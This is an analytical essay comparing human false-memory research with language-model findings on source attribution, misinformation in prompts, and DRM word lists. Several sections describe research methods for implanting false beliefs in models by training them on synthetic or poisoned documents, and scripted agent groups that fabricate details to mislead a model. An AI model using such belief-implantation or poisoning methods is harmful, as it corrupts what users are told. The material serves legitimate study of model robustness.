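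To demonstrate a sleeper effect, an experimenter must show that belief rises over time. If belief falls more slowly among people who distrusted the source than among people who trusted it, the two groups may end up with the same level of belief even though no one became more persuaded. The fiction experiments show a different effect, because readers gave false answers soon after reading, when they still knew the answers came from a story.

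### Why next-word training can leave out the origin

A language model can end up with a claim but no source without forgetting anything. During training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text:

loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token in the text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The Daily Herring, a satirical newspaper, reports that Norway will pay its teachers in fish."

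1. When the program reaches "fish", it adjusts the weights to make that word more probable after the words before it. The adjustment may connect "fish" with the newspaper, with Norwegian teachers, or with both. Any of these lowers the loss.
2. The newspaper's name comes before the claim, so the model learns to predict the name from whatever precedes it. Nothing in this sentence trains the model to go from the claim back to the newspaper.
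3. Other pages may repeat the claim without mentioning the newspaper. They strengthen the connection between Norwegian teachers and fish and leave the newspaper out.
4. At no point does the program check whether the model can say where the claim came from. The model gets practice at this only if some text gives the claim first and the source afterwards.

The model may still learn to connect the claim with the newspaper, especially if the newspaper's name helps it predict other stories published there. But it can reach a low loss without being able to name the newspaper when asked about the claim.

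Training does leave some trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers gave a model six successive stages of additional training, then averaged its internal activity on test prompts about the material from each stage. In each of the four runs shown, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. The model therefore kept information about how recently it had learned the material, which in people would be closer to a sense of freshness than to a memory of the source.

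### Teaching a model to name the document

When ordinary text does not connect claims to their sources, engineers can add the connection. For *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) created 100,000 short documents about invented people, with sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams." Each fact belonged to only one document, and each document had an identifier built from the surnames of the people in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to answer with an identifier, and tested it on the other half.

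When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right document. Khalifa and his co-authors suggest that the model had connected the identifier with the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. In more than half of these cases, the model had the fact without its source, although the training text had named the source each time the fact appeared. The method also depended on training with several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order.

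An identifier at the end of the document was enough for the model to name its source, if it learned to recite the rest of the document after answering and before naming the source. This looks a little like a person picturing a page before remembering which book it was in. Putting the identifier only at the end also avoids filling the training text with identifiers, which made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

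In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from template sentences to longer and more varied documents: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional texts that the models could not have seen. They identified each document by its title. With these documents, placing the title after every fact brought little improvement, so they developed active indexing, which adds many synthetic exercises. Some give the model a title and ask about the document's contents, and others ask it to combine facts from several documents and cite each one.

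The researchers also tested how much of a document a model needs before it can give the document's title. The table shows how often versions of Qwen-2.5, a model with seven billion weights, gave the right title as their first choice for the fictional texts.

| What the model receives | Title at the end | Title at the end, more repetitions | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
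| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More repetition in training almost tripled the model's success with whole documents, but made it slightly worse at naming the source of its own answers. The model had stored many of the titles but could seldom recall a title from a fact. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that models often encode facts but cannot recall them when the question takes an unfamiliar form.

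Larger models answer far more factual questions correctly than smaller ones, but without special training they are not much better at citing sources for their answers. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations matched the paper behind the question. The test was strict, counting any other paper as wrong even if it supported the answer. On questions based on Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject, 23% of the model's citations supported the claim.

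Few researchers have tried to train language models to link facts to their sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of work on generating text with evidence, found that 72% of approaches to citing sources from a model's weights tested existing models without altering their design or training data.

### Claims from unreliable sources

A model might learn to trust some sources less than others without being able to name the sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with labels that had no meaning beforehand. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source and "xyz" is the alias.

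In the first stage of training, one tag always introduced correct statements. Separate questions and answers in the training text confirmed these statements, for example by identifying the alias xyz as a queen. Another tag always introduced statements that the questions and answers contradicted. In the second stage, the model read statements about new aliases with the same two tags but no questions and answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a statement was correct.

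The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the reliable tag had introduced them. It had learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well, so it had stored what the unreliable source said but made less use of it when answering. A reader of fiction would have to do the same to enjoy a story without picking up its errors.

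The difference was small, though it grew with model size, and it shrank when the tags predicted truth less reliably. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. Training may have taught the model to discount statements with the unreliable tag without teaching it to give those with the reliable tag more weight than those with an unfamiliar one.

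Models also need evidence about which source is right. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that models came to favour reliable sources after training on examples that agreed with those sources and contradicted the unreliable ones. Much false text on the web may come without examples that contradict it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models adopt a claim more readily when its source merely looks credible. They trained models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, as true. They rewrote the documents to quote well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody in particular. The models adopted the claim to about the same degree in all three cases. They adopted it somewhat less when everyday language replaced technical language, but that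 change also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

This is compatible with the experiment with tags. In each version of Slocum's documents, thousands of texts agreed, and none showed that a source was wrong or stated that the claim was false. The result therefore concerns how reputable a source seems and leaves open how a model would respond to an explicit warning.

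Slocum and colleagues also show that a model can learn a label together with a claim and use it for something other than judging truth. They put an identical tag at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to produce the tag itself. This made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but its answers on the subject still largely agreed with the claim. It is reasonable that the tag had little effect on whether the model treated the claim as true, since the tag carried no information about truth.

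Some models trained without this tag named the implanted claim when the researchers asked them what false information they had recently learned, but they named it about as often when asked about true information. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the claim was unusually prominent in the models' processing, and that the models had not recognised it as false. This fits the finding that models retain information about how recently they learned something.

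Forgetting the source cannot be the whole explanation, because models sometimes give the source little weight even when it is in the context window. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified which of two sources had the better record 99 to 100% of the time, yet swapping the sources' records changed the models' choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models identified the better source about as well and relied on it much more.

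*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) also reports differences between models. Its prompts attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source was right. A Gemma model adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated reliability was 20%, and in 58.6% when it was 90%. A Qwen model adopted the wrong answer in roughly a quarter of cases regardless of the stated reliability.

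*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. Rereading Marsh's stories also made the false facts in them more influential. The two effects may have different causes, because the models had the repeated claims in their prompts when they answered, while Marsh's readers answered from memory.

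### The article that LLaMA-2 cited

When Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to cite a source for its description of detritivores, organisms that feed on dead matter, the model made up an article and summarised it. They call this source amnesia, but the made-up reference does not show whether the model lost a connection between the description and a source in later training or never formed one. The model gave a citation because it was asked for one, and a lost or missing connection would explain why the citation was not real.

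Loss of the source seems the least likely explanation here. Textbooks, encyclopedias and websites all explain what detritivores are, so the description probably had no single source. A biology teacher might also be unable to say where she learned the word, but she could admit that or look up a suitable reference. In written text, a citation usually follows a request for one, and the model had been trained on enough citations to produce one with a plausible title. Early chatbots often invented references. Huang and colleagues cite two studies, published in 2023 and 2024, in which 86% and up to 91.4% of the references were fabricated.

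The simplest test is to ask for the citation several times in separate conversations. If the model cites a different article each time, it is probably making them up, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done with Kalai's birthday. If it keeps citing the same wrong article, something in its weights probably connects that title with the subject.

To find out whether the model ever stored the source, researchers need to know what was in the training text. If no source appeared near the claim, the model had little opportunity to learn one. If a source did appear, researchers can give the model stronger cues, such as the whole document or a choice between several titles. Identifying the source from these cues would show that the model had stored it but could not retrieve it from the claim alone. To show that the model had lost the source, researchers would need copies saved at different points in training,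 where an earlier copy names the source and a later one does not.

A correct citation also needs checking, because the model may have inferred the source instead of remembering it. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines this problem in models that answer with a document in the context window. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document supports the answer or is irrelevant, but it names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. It could do this by rereading the document, by judging whether the answer fits what it already knows, or by using a trace left from when it produced the answer. Only the last of these would resemble remembering the source.

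When a model cites documents from its training, the corresponding shortcut is to guess a title that suits the topic. Huang and colleagues checked for this shortcut by ranking the 6,822 titles of their fictional texts by how close each was in meaning to a question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. Where the titles were least helpful, the model with active indexing still got 40% of its citations right, so it had learned connections between facts and documents that it could not have guessed from the titles alone.

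## False memories produced by suggestion

Marsh's readers picked up false facts about the world from stories. False information received after an event can also change what people report about it, even when they saw the event themselves. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. It is a particular worry in court because witnesses have usually talked to the police, and often to each other, before they testify.

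### Leading questions and planted events

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. They asked five groups of nine how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, but used a different verb for each group: "hit", "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 mph for "smashed into". The cars' real speed had little effect on the estimates, which averaged 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1 mph for staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 mph.

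A student unsure whether the cars were going 30 or 40 mph may have chosen the number that fit the verb, without remembering the crash any differently. To test whether the verb also changed memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another 150 students a film containing a four-second accident. They asked 50 students about the cars' speed using the verb "smashed", asked 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group (32%) said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group (14%) and 6 in the group with no speed question (12%).

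Higher speed estimates explain only part of this difference. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn afterwards merge into one memory, so they can no longer tell where a detail came from. But students who didn't remember whether there was glass might also have been more likely to guess "yes" if their question had said "smashed", so the second experiment did not show which explanation was right.

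Later experimenters planted specific details, which led people who had seen a stop sign to recall a yield sign. Others planted whole events. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults short accounts of four events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of them, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five. Seven participants (29%) said they remembered the invented event fully or in part. Many children do get lost, so some of the seven may have been recalling something real.

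### Does the original memory survive?

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza disputed that suggestion damages the original memory at all. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) explain the disagreement with the example of Mike, who sees a robber steal a hammer and later hears about a screwdriver. If Mike then says the robber took a screwdriver, there are several possible reasons:

- Altered memory: the suggestion changed or erased his memory of the hammer.
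- Blocked memory: the memory is intact, but the screwdriver comes to mind instead.
- Changed answer: his memory of the hammer is as good or bad as it would have been anyway. He may have forgotten the tool and be repeating what he heard, or he may remember both tools and trust the other account more. He may also be saying what he thinks the questioner wants.

The usual test asks people to choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. Suppose 100 people see the hammer and nobody misleads them. If 40 remember it and 60 guess, about 70 will choose correctly. Suppose another 100 people see the hammer but later hear about a screwdriver instead, and again 40 remember the hammer. Of the other 60, 30 choose the screwdriver because they remember hearing about it, and 30 guess. About 55 will choose correctly, even though the suggestion has not damaged anyone's memory of the hammer.

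McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore designed a modified test that leaves out the screwdriver and offers a choice between a hammer and a wrench. In the example, both groups should now get 70 right. If the misled group scored lower, some of its members must have lost the memory of the hammer or be unable to retrieve it. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference and concluded that they didn't need to assume either kind of damage.

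Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, agreed that this was plausible but replied that the test might be too insensitive. In the example, if the suggestion erased the memory of the hammer for 10 of the 40 people who would have remembered it, five of them would still guess correctly. The group's score would fall only from 70 to 65, a difference that could easily be missed in a small experiment. When later experimenters timed people on the modified test, misled participants were as accurate as the others but took longer to answer, so the suggestion interfered in some way that did not show in their accuracy.

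The modified test can distinguish a damaged or blocked memory from a changed answer, but not damage from blocking, since both would lower the score. To show that a memory was only blocked, an experimenter would have to bring it back, for instance with a better cue.

### False passages in the context window

A false claim can reach a language model through its context window or its training data, and the possible effects on the original memory differ. Text in the context window leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot alter a fact stored there. Researchers can check this by asking again in a new conversation, which they cannot do with a witness. The false text may still block the model's access to the fact while it is in the context window, or it may only change the answer. Training on false text does change the weights, so it could alter the stored fact, block access to it, or only change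 the answer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested the first case on a large scale. Their benchmark, MISBENCH, has 431,113 questions and about 10.3 million passages written by a language model, three-quarters of them false. They first asked twelve models the questions without any passage. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one false passage. The model could choose its original answer, the passage's answer, an irrelevant answer, "Unsure" or "Not in the option". They then calculated:

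memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + passage's answers)

The ratio was below 20% for every model, so the models adopted the passage's answer at least four times as often as they kept their own. When the researchers supplied a true passage alongside the false one, the models generally favoured the passage that agreed with what they already knew, and larger models had a stronger preference for it. This suggests the stored fact still had some influence when the false text was present.

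Peng and his co-authors also asked the models whether a passage was misinformation. For passages containing simple factual errors, GPT-4o answered yes 91% of the time when it knew the fact and 88% when it did not. These are hit rates without false-alarm rates, so a bias towards answering "yes" could inflate them. Such a bias probably explains why the version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights detected 73% of these passages when it knew the fact, while the version with 7 billion detected 14%.

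Models may adopt false passages readily partly because of instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches them to follow requests. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared four small open models before and after this training, and also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They used 1,464 questions with persuasive false paragraphs. One question was which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the paragraph supported Virginia on the grounds that English settlers founded Jamestown there in 1607.

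The researchers counted how often a model switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph. They also varied where the paragraph appeared in the conversation. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on one of the three question sets.

| Position of the false paragraph | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message with the question | 46.9% | 67.1% |
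| In a turn labelled as the model's own | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| In a separate message from the user | 52.3% | 77.3% |

Before tuning, all four models were most easily misled by text in their own turn. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5 were most easily misled by a separate message from the user. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant's side of the conversation to the user's. But on the question set in the table, those three models switched more often after tuning wherever the paragraph was placed, so tuning seems to have made them more likely to adopt false text from either side. The comparison is a little rough, because untuned models have no built-in markers for the speakers and the researchers had to write their own.

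### Agents that mislead one another

False text can also come from other language models. In the Mandela effect, many people share the same false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect in groups of agents, which are programs that run on language models and exchange messages. Their benchmark, MANBENCH, has 4,838 multiple-choice questions. A model first answers each question alone, then reads a discussion in which other agents argue for a wrong answer, and answers again.

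In some groups, the agents had no particular roles. In others, one agent stated the wrong answer, another made up details to support it, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before giving in. The table shows, for six of the 13 models, the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Discussion without roles | Discussion with roles | Summary of a discussion without roles |
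|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 35.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 31.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 56.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 63.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 99.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 68.7% | 47.7% |

For the last column, the researchers condensed the discussion into a short summary and gave it to the model in a new conversation. The model's weights had not changed, so no memory had decayed. It was reading a shorter text with fewer arguments. The researchers, however, describe this as a test of long-term memory and attribute the generally lower rates to memory decay. In a new conversation without the summary, the model should return to its original answers, apart from random variation. The false belief lasted only in the saved text, which is still a practical risk because many agents keep notes for later use. The results for summaries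 of discussions with roles are hard to interpret because the figures conflict. GPT-5 reportedly lost 1.67% of its correct answers, yet its error rate rose from 17.63% to 39.33%.

Knowing a subject well gave the models little protection from groups without roles. On general knowledge, their error rate averaged 9% when they answered alone, and they lost 48% of their correct answers after the discussion. On history and events, their error rate averaged 50%, and they lost 52%. The readers of stories with false facts showed the same pattern.

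Adding agents did not always increase a group's influence. In experiments with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, groups with roles had the most effect at six agents. With nine or more, the model made fewer errors than it had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, coordinated group made the model suspicious. But resisting the group would only return the model to its original error rate, so something about the longer discussions must also have improved its answers.

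### Error, deference or reasonable trust

A model that adopts a false answer from a document may be following instructions. Han and colleagues told their models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", so a model that answered "Virginia" was arguably doing as asked. When they also told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate of switching on one question set fell by about 69%, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 20%. Much of GPT-4o's apparent suggestibility therefore came from following the original instruction. The open models hardly changed, because they either did not recognise the errors or did not follow the new instruction.

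Trusting a document over stored knowledge is often sensible. A model's weights contain no information about events after its training, so a user may paste in a news report because the model's knowledge is out of date. Some of the false passages in MISBENCH give dates in the future, and others describe a different person or thing with the same name. A model that answers from one of these may have read it correctly. There is a stronger case for calling the model's answer an error in MANBENCH, where the questions have definite answers and the model had answered them correctly on its own. Even there, agreement among several others would normally be some evidence for an answer.

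McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test left the suggested answer out of the options, but all of these experiments included it. The modified test would be easy to run on a model. After reading the paragraph about Virginia, the model would choose between Delaware and Massachusetts. If it chose Delaware as often as a model that had not read the paragraph, the false text had changed its answer without interfering with its access to the fact. If it chose Delaware less often, the text had interfered with that access.

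By the four tests, models resemble people only to a limited extent in this first case. Models replace a correct answer with a suggested one, but people in misinformation experiments answer from memory, while these models had the false text in their input. The conditions overlap in that prior knowledge protects both people and models less than one might expect. As for the mechanism, the suggestion cannot have altered the stored fact, and the experiments do not show whether it blocked retrieval of that fact. The remedies also differ, since deleting the false text or starting a new conversation completely removes its influence on a model.

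### False facts learned in training

Training can make a model state a falsehood even when its prompt contains no false text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight open models on texts that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They used 1,000 such statements for each country and trained control models on the same texts with the true capitals. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the true and false capitals as the end of a sentence. The false capital was more probable in 95.8 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

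The researchers also used the models' knowledge in a game. Eight cards carry the names of cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model cannot see all the cards, but it answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers.

False training had much less effect here. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, favoured the false capital 99.4% of the time in the direct comparison, but its answers led to the false card in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% for its control. They led to the correct card in 88.4% of games, so the model must have retained the true capital in a form it could use. The effect was larger in Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, whose answers led to the false card in 13.4% of games and to the correct card in 61.7%, down from 88.1% for its control.

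Similarly, misled people can still pick out the hammer when the screwdriver is not one of the options. The false training had changed the answer to one kind of question without fully replacing the fact. The models may also have learned to complete the false statement without being able to apply it to a question in another form, much as Calderon and colleagues' models could recall some facts in only one direction.

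Asking a model for a fact may also fail to reveal that training on false statements has weakened its preference for the correct answer. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital for some countries, but by a very narrow margin. These countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which it switched from the correct card to the false one.

Slocum and colleagues, who trained models to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, tested how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They checked whether it used the claim in reasoning several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled that for facts learned normally. Training on many varied documents often produced beliefs that passed these tests, while simple prompting and direct edits to the weights did not. Claims that contradicted basic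 world knowledge remained fragile. These findings may help explain the results of the game, because the capital of France is a very basic fact and the false statements about it followed a small set of templates.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After training on 100 passages from the posts, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. In another experiment, passages that combined the true figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" still led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers, and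 checking only for the wrong number would have missed them.

These errors are closer to human misremembering than errors caused by a false passage in the prompt, because the model is answering from what it has stored. The conditions are less similar, since a single verb changed what Loftus and Palmer's students reported a week later, while these models were trained on a hundred passages or a thousand statements. The mechanism is partly comparable. False training changes the store that holds the fact, as in the altered-memory account of human memory, but the game shows that the old and new answers can coexist.

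### Corrections and the continued influence effect

People often keep using a claim after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments published in 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke. The effect was smaller when the messages supplied another cause, which suggests that people keep using the false claim partly because rejecting it would leave part of the story unexplained.

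Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct their models in two ways. Further training that left out the false capitals did not help. In one experiment, a model gave the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and 146 after it. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers, and the models then favoured the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons. In the game, however, they chose the correct card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the eight at random. Control models that had never learned the false capitals chose correctly 88.4% of the time after the same training.

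Like Johnson and Seifert's participants, the models could give the corrected fact but made errors when they had to use it. The participants drew conclusions that followed from the false claim, whereas the models' answers led to the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. In most of the other games, the answers led to an unrelated city, because the models answered "true" about as often when the correct answer was "false" as when it was "true". The combination of false and corrective training had damaged their ability to answer this kind of question, and the false claim no longer guided their choices.

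The damage also depended on how the researchers put the falsehoods into the training text. When they added false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models still chose the right card in 82.7% of games.

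## False memories produced by related words

Loftus and Palmer's students reported broken glass after a question that implied a violent crash. People also falsely remember things that nobody suggested to them. The best-known demonstration is the DRM experiment, a word-list procedure named after James Deese, who devised it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995.

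### One list and one missing word

An experimenter slowly reads out fifteen words: *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*. Participants then write down every word they can recall, or they do some arithmetic and then judge single words as old (on the list, like *bed*) or new (not on the list, like *sky*). The list's critical lure is *sleep*, which was not on the list but is related to all fifteen words.

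In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students wrote down the lure for 40% of the lists. In the second, which used longer lists, students did so for 55%. They recalled the words after half of these lists and did arithmetic after the other half, then took a recognition test at the end. For each word they called old, they chose "remember" if they vividly remembered hearing it and "know" if they did not. The table shows the percentage of words they called old, with the percentage they claimed to remember vividly in brackets.

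| Test word | Lists they had recalled | Lists followed by arithmetic | Lists they had not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| List words | 79% (57%) | 65% (41%) | 11% (2%) |
| Critical lures | 81% (58%) | 72% (38%) | 16% (3%) |

The students accepted lures at least as often as words they had heard, and they reported vividly remembering both about equally often. They accepted few lures from lists they had not heard, so a general tendency to say "old" cannot explain these results.

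*How gist and association affect false memory* (Chang, Brainerd and colleagues, 2025) reports newer norms for 55 word lists. Earlier norms came from people who had first tried to recall the words, which can change how they do on a later recognition test. Chang and her co-authors left out the recall test and played 19 lists to each of 530 students, in three rounds with two minutes of arithmetic before each recognition test. The students accepted 66% of the list words and 60% of the lures. These averages give a d' of only 0.16 for telling list words from lures.

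### Activation and monitoring

The activation-monitoring account explains the error in two stages. In the first, hearing a word activates it in memory, and some of the activation spreads to associated words. Psychologists estimate the strength of an association by saying a word such as "bed" and counting how many people answer "sleep". Each of the fifteen words on the list adds some activation to "sleep", so no single word has to bring it to mind.

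The second stage is source monitoring. A woman who finds *sleep* familiar at the test can reject it if she remembers how *bed* and *snore* sounded but not how *sleep* did. Often she remembers few details about any of the words, so having none for *sleep* is only weak evidence that she didn't hear it. She may also have thought of *sleep* while listening and later believe she heard it. This error of reality monitoring would explain why people claim to remember lures vividly.

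If the account is right, lists with stronger associations should produce more false memories. Chang and colleagues tested this against a rival predictor, gist strength, which they measured by asking another 150 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly the words of each list were related in meaning. Taken separately, association and gist strength correlated about equally with false recognition (0.53 and 0.50). But lists that score high on one tend to score high on the other, so the researchers also entered both into the same regression, along with properties such as word frequency. In that regression, of the two, only association predicted false recall, and only gist strength significantly predicted false recognition.

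The activation-monitoring account therefore seems to fit recall better than recognition. False recognition fits fuzzy-trace theory better, since that theory holds that people store the meaning of a list separately from its words. Lists whose real words people recalled well also produced fewer false memories, as both theories predict. The distinction between recall and recognition matters for language models because the experiments on them described below tested recognition.

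### GPT-4.1 and two smaller models

In the revised version of *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani gave models 120 words to study, from eight lists with lures such as *anger*, *bread* and *doctor*. Half of the 48 words on the test were studied words, three from each list. The rest were the eight lures, the lures of four lists that the models had not studied, and 12 other words from those four lists. The models took the test either immediately or after doing five sums such as 5 + 3.

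OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word. It accepted 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, accepted no lures.

GPT-4.1's figure of 11.4% is based on only eight lures from studied lists. A single run tests each lure once, so its rate must be a multiple of 12.5%. The 11.4% must therefore combine several runs, but the paper does not state how many. If every run was complete, there were at least eleven. Eleven runs would mean 10 acceptances out of 88, and all ten could have come from one lure that the model accepted in ten of the eleven runs. More runs would not solve this problem, because they repeat the same eight lists.

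Mistral and Llama had one run per condition, with settings that always produce the same answers. Even a test this small can rule out a human error rate, because someone with a 60% chance of accepting each lure, independently of the others, would reject all eight less than once in a thousand tests.

The z values introduced with d' allow a fairer comparison between people and GPT-4.1, since people call more words old in general. The gap between lures and other unstudied words is:

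GPT-4.1: z(0.114) − z(0.053) = −1.21 + 1.62 = 0.41

Roediger and McDermott's students, after arithmetic: z(0.72) − z(0.11) = 0.58 + 1.23 = 1.81

Comparing the students' lures with lures from lists they had not heard lowers the human gap to 1.58, so GPT-4.1's gap is about a quarter of the human one. GPT-4.1's gap might be slightly larger, because the paper's results table does not specify whether the 11.4% covers only the eight lures from studied lists or all twelve lures. If it covers all twelve, and the model accepted the other four only as often as ordinary unstudied words, then it accepted about 14.5% of the eight, and its gap would be 0.56.

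People and GPT-4.1 differ much more in how well they distinguish lures from studied words. The students accepted lures slightly more often than the words they had heard, which gives a d' of −0.20 and means they could not tell the two apart. GPT-4.1 nearly always could, with a d' of about 3.2 after the usual correction for a perfect hit rate on 24 studied words.

Cao and colleagues claim a "parallel susceptibility to DRM-style false memories", though they acknowledge that models are more accurate than people. "Parallel" is too strong. GPT-4.1 errs in the same direction as people, but its error is much smaller, the evidence comes from only eight lists, and the other two models do not show the error. The researchers also use the same accepted lures as evidence for a separate likeness, that models generalise as people do.

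### The effect of model size

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a DRM experiment alongside tests of attention and mental flexibility. They used a small and a large version of three open models. The first message of a conversation contained all the lists, and each later message asked whether one word had been on them. The researchers repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt's wording and layout. They report accuracy, which the table converts into the percentage of words that each model accepted.

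| Model | Weights | Critical lures | Unrelated words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 | 72 billion | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The smaller Qwen accepted the most lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so its errors came from a general tendency to answer "yes." The smaller Gemma and Llama show the DRM pattern, since they accepted some lures and no unrelated words.

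The smaller Gemma comes closest to people. Its acceptance rate for unrelated words is zero, so the gap in z units depends on how that zero is corrected. Counting each of the 18 unrelated words once gives a gap of about 1.1. Treating all 30 variations as separate trials gives about 2.3, which is larger than the human gap. This Gemma may separate lures from unrelated words about as sharply as people do, but it is much less likely to call either kind old.

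The larger models almost never made the error, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that they are not susceptible to it. The researchers had stored the larger models' weights at reduced precision to save memory, which is more likely to hurt performance than help it. The paper's human data are less reliable. People's accuracy on lures is 30% in the main text but 63% in the appendix, and the number of lists is 12 in one and 18 in the other. The norms for 55 lists are a safer basis for comparison.

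### A list that stays readable

de Langis and her co-authors suggest that large models encode words more reliably than human short-term memory does. A simpler explanation is that the models still had the list in front of them. Roediger and McDermott's students heard each word once and then it was gone. If they had kept a printed copy, they would hardly ever have accepted *sleep*, and nobody would have called the result a test of memory.

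As Cao and colleagues explain, induction heads, which are parts of a transformer, find an earlier passage that matches the current tokens and copy what followed it. When the question is about *bed*, the network can find an exact match in the list. There is none for *sleep*, but the network compares numerical representations, and those of *sleep* and *slumber* are similar, so a lure may still produce a partial match. A small model that distinguishes poorly between partial and exact matches would accept some lures. This is a conjecture, but it would be a rough counterpart to spreading activation in a model that still has access to the whole list.

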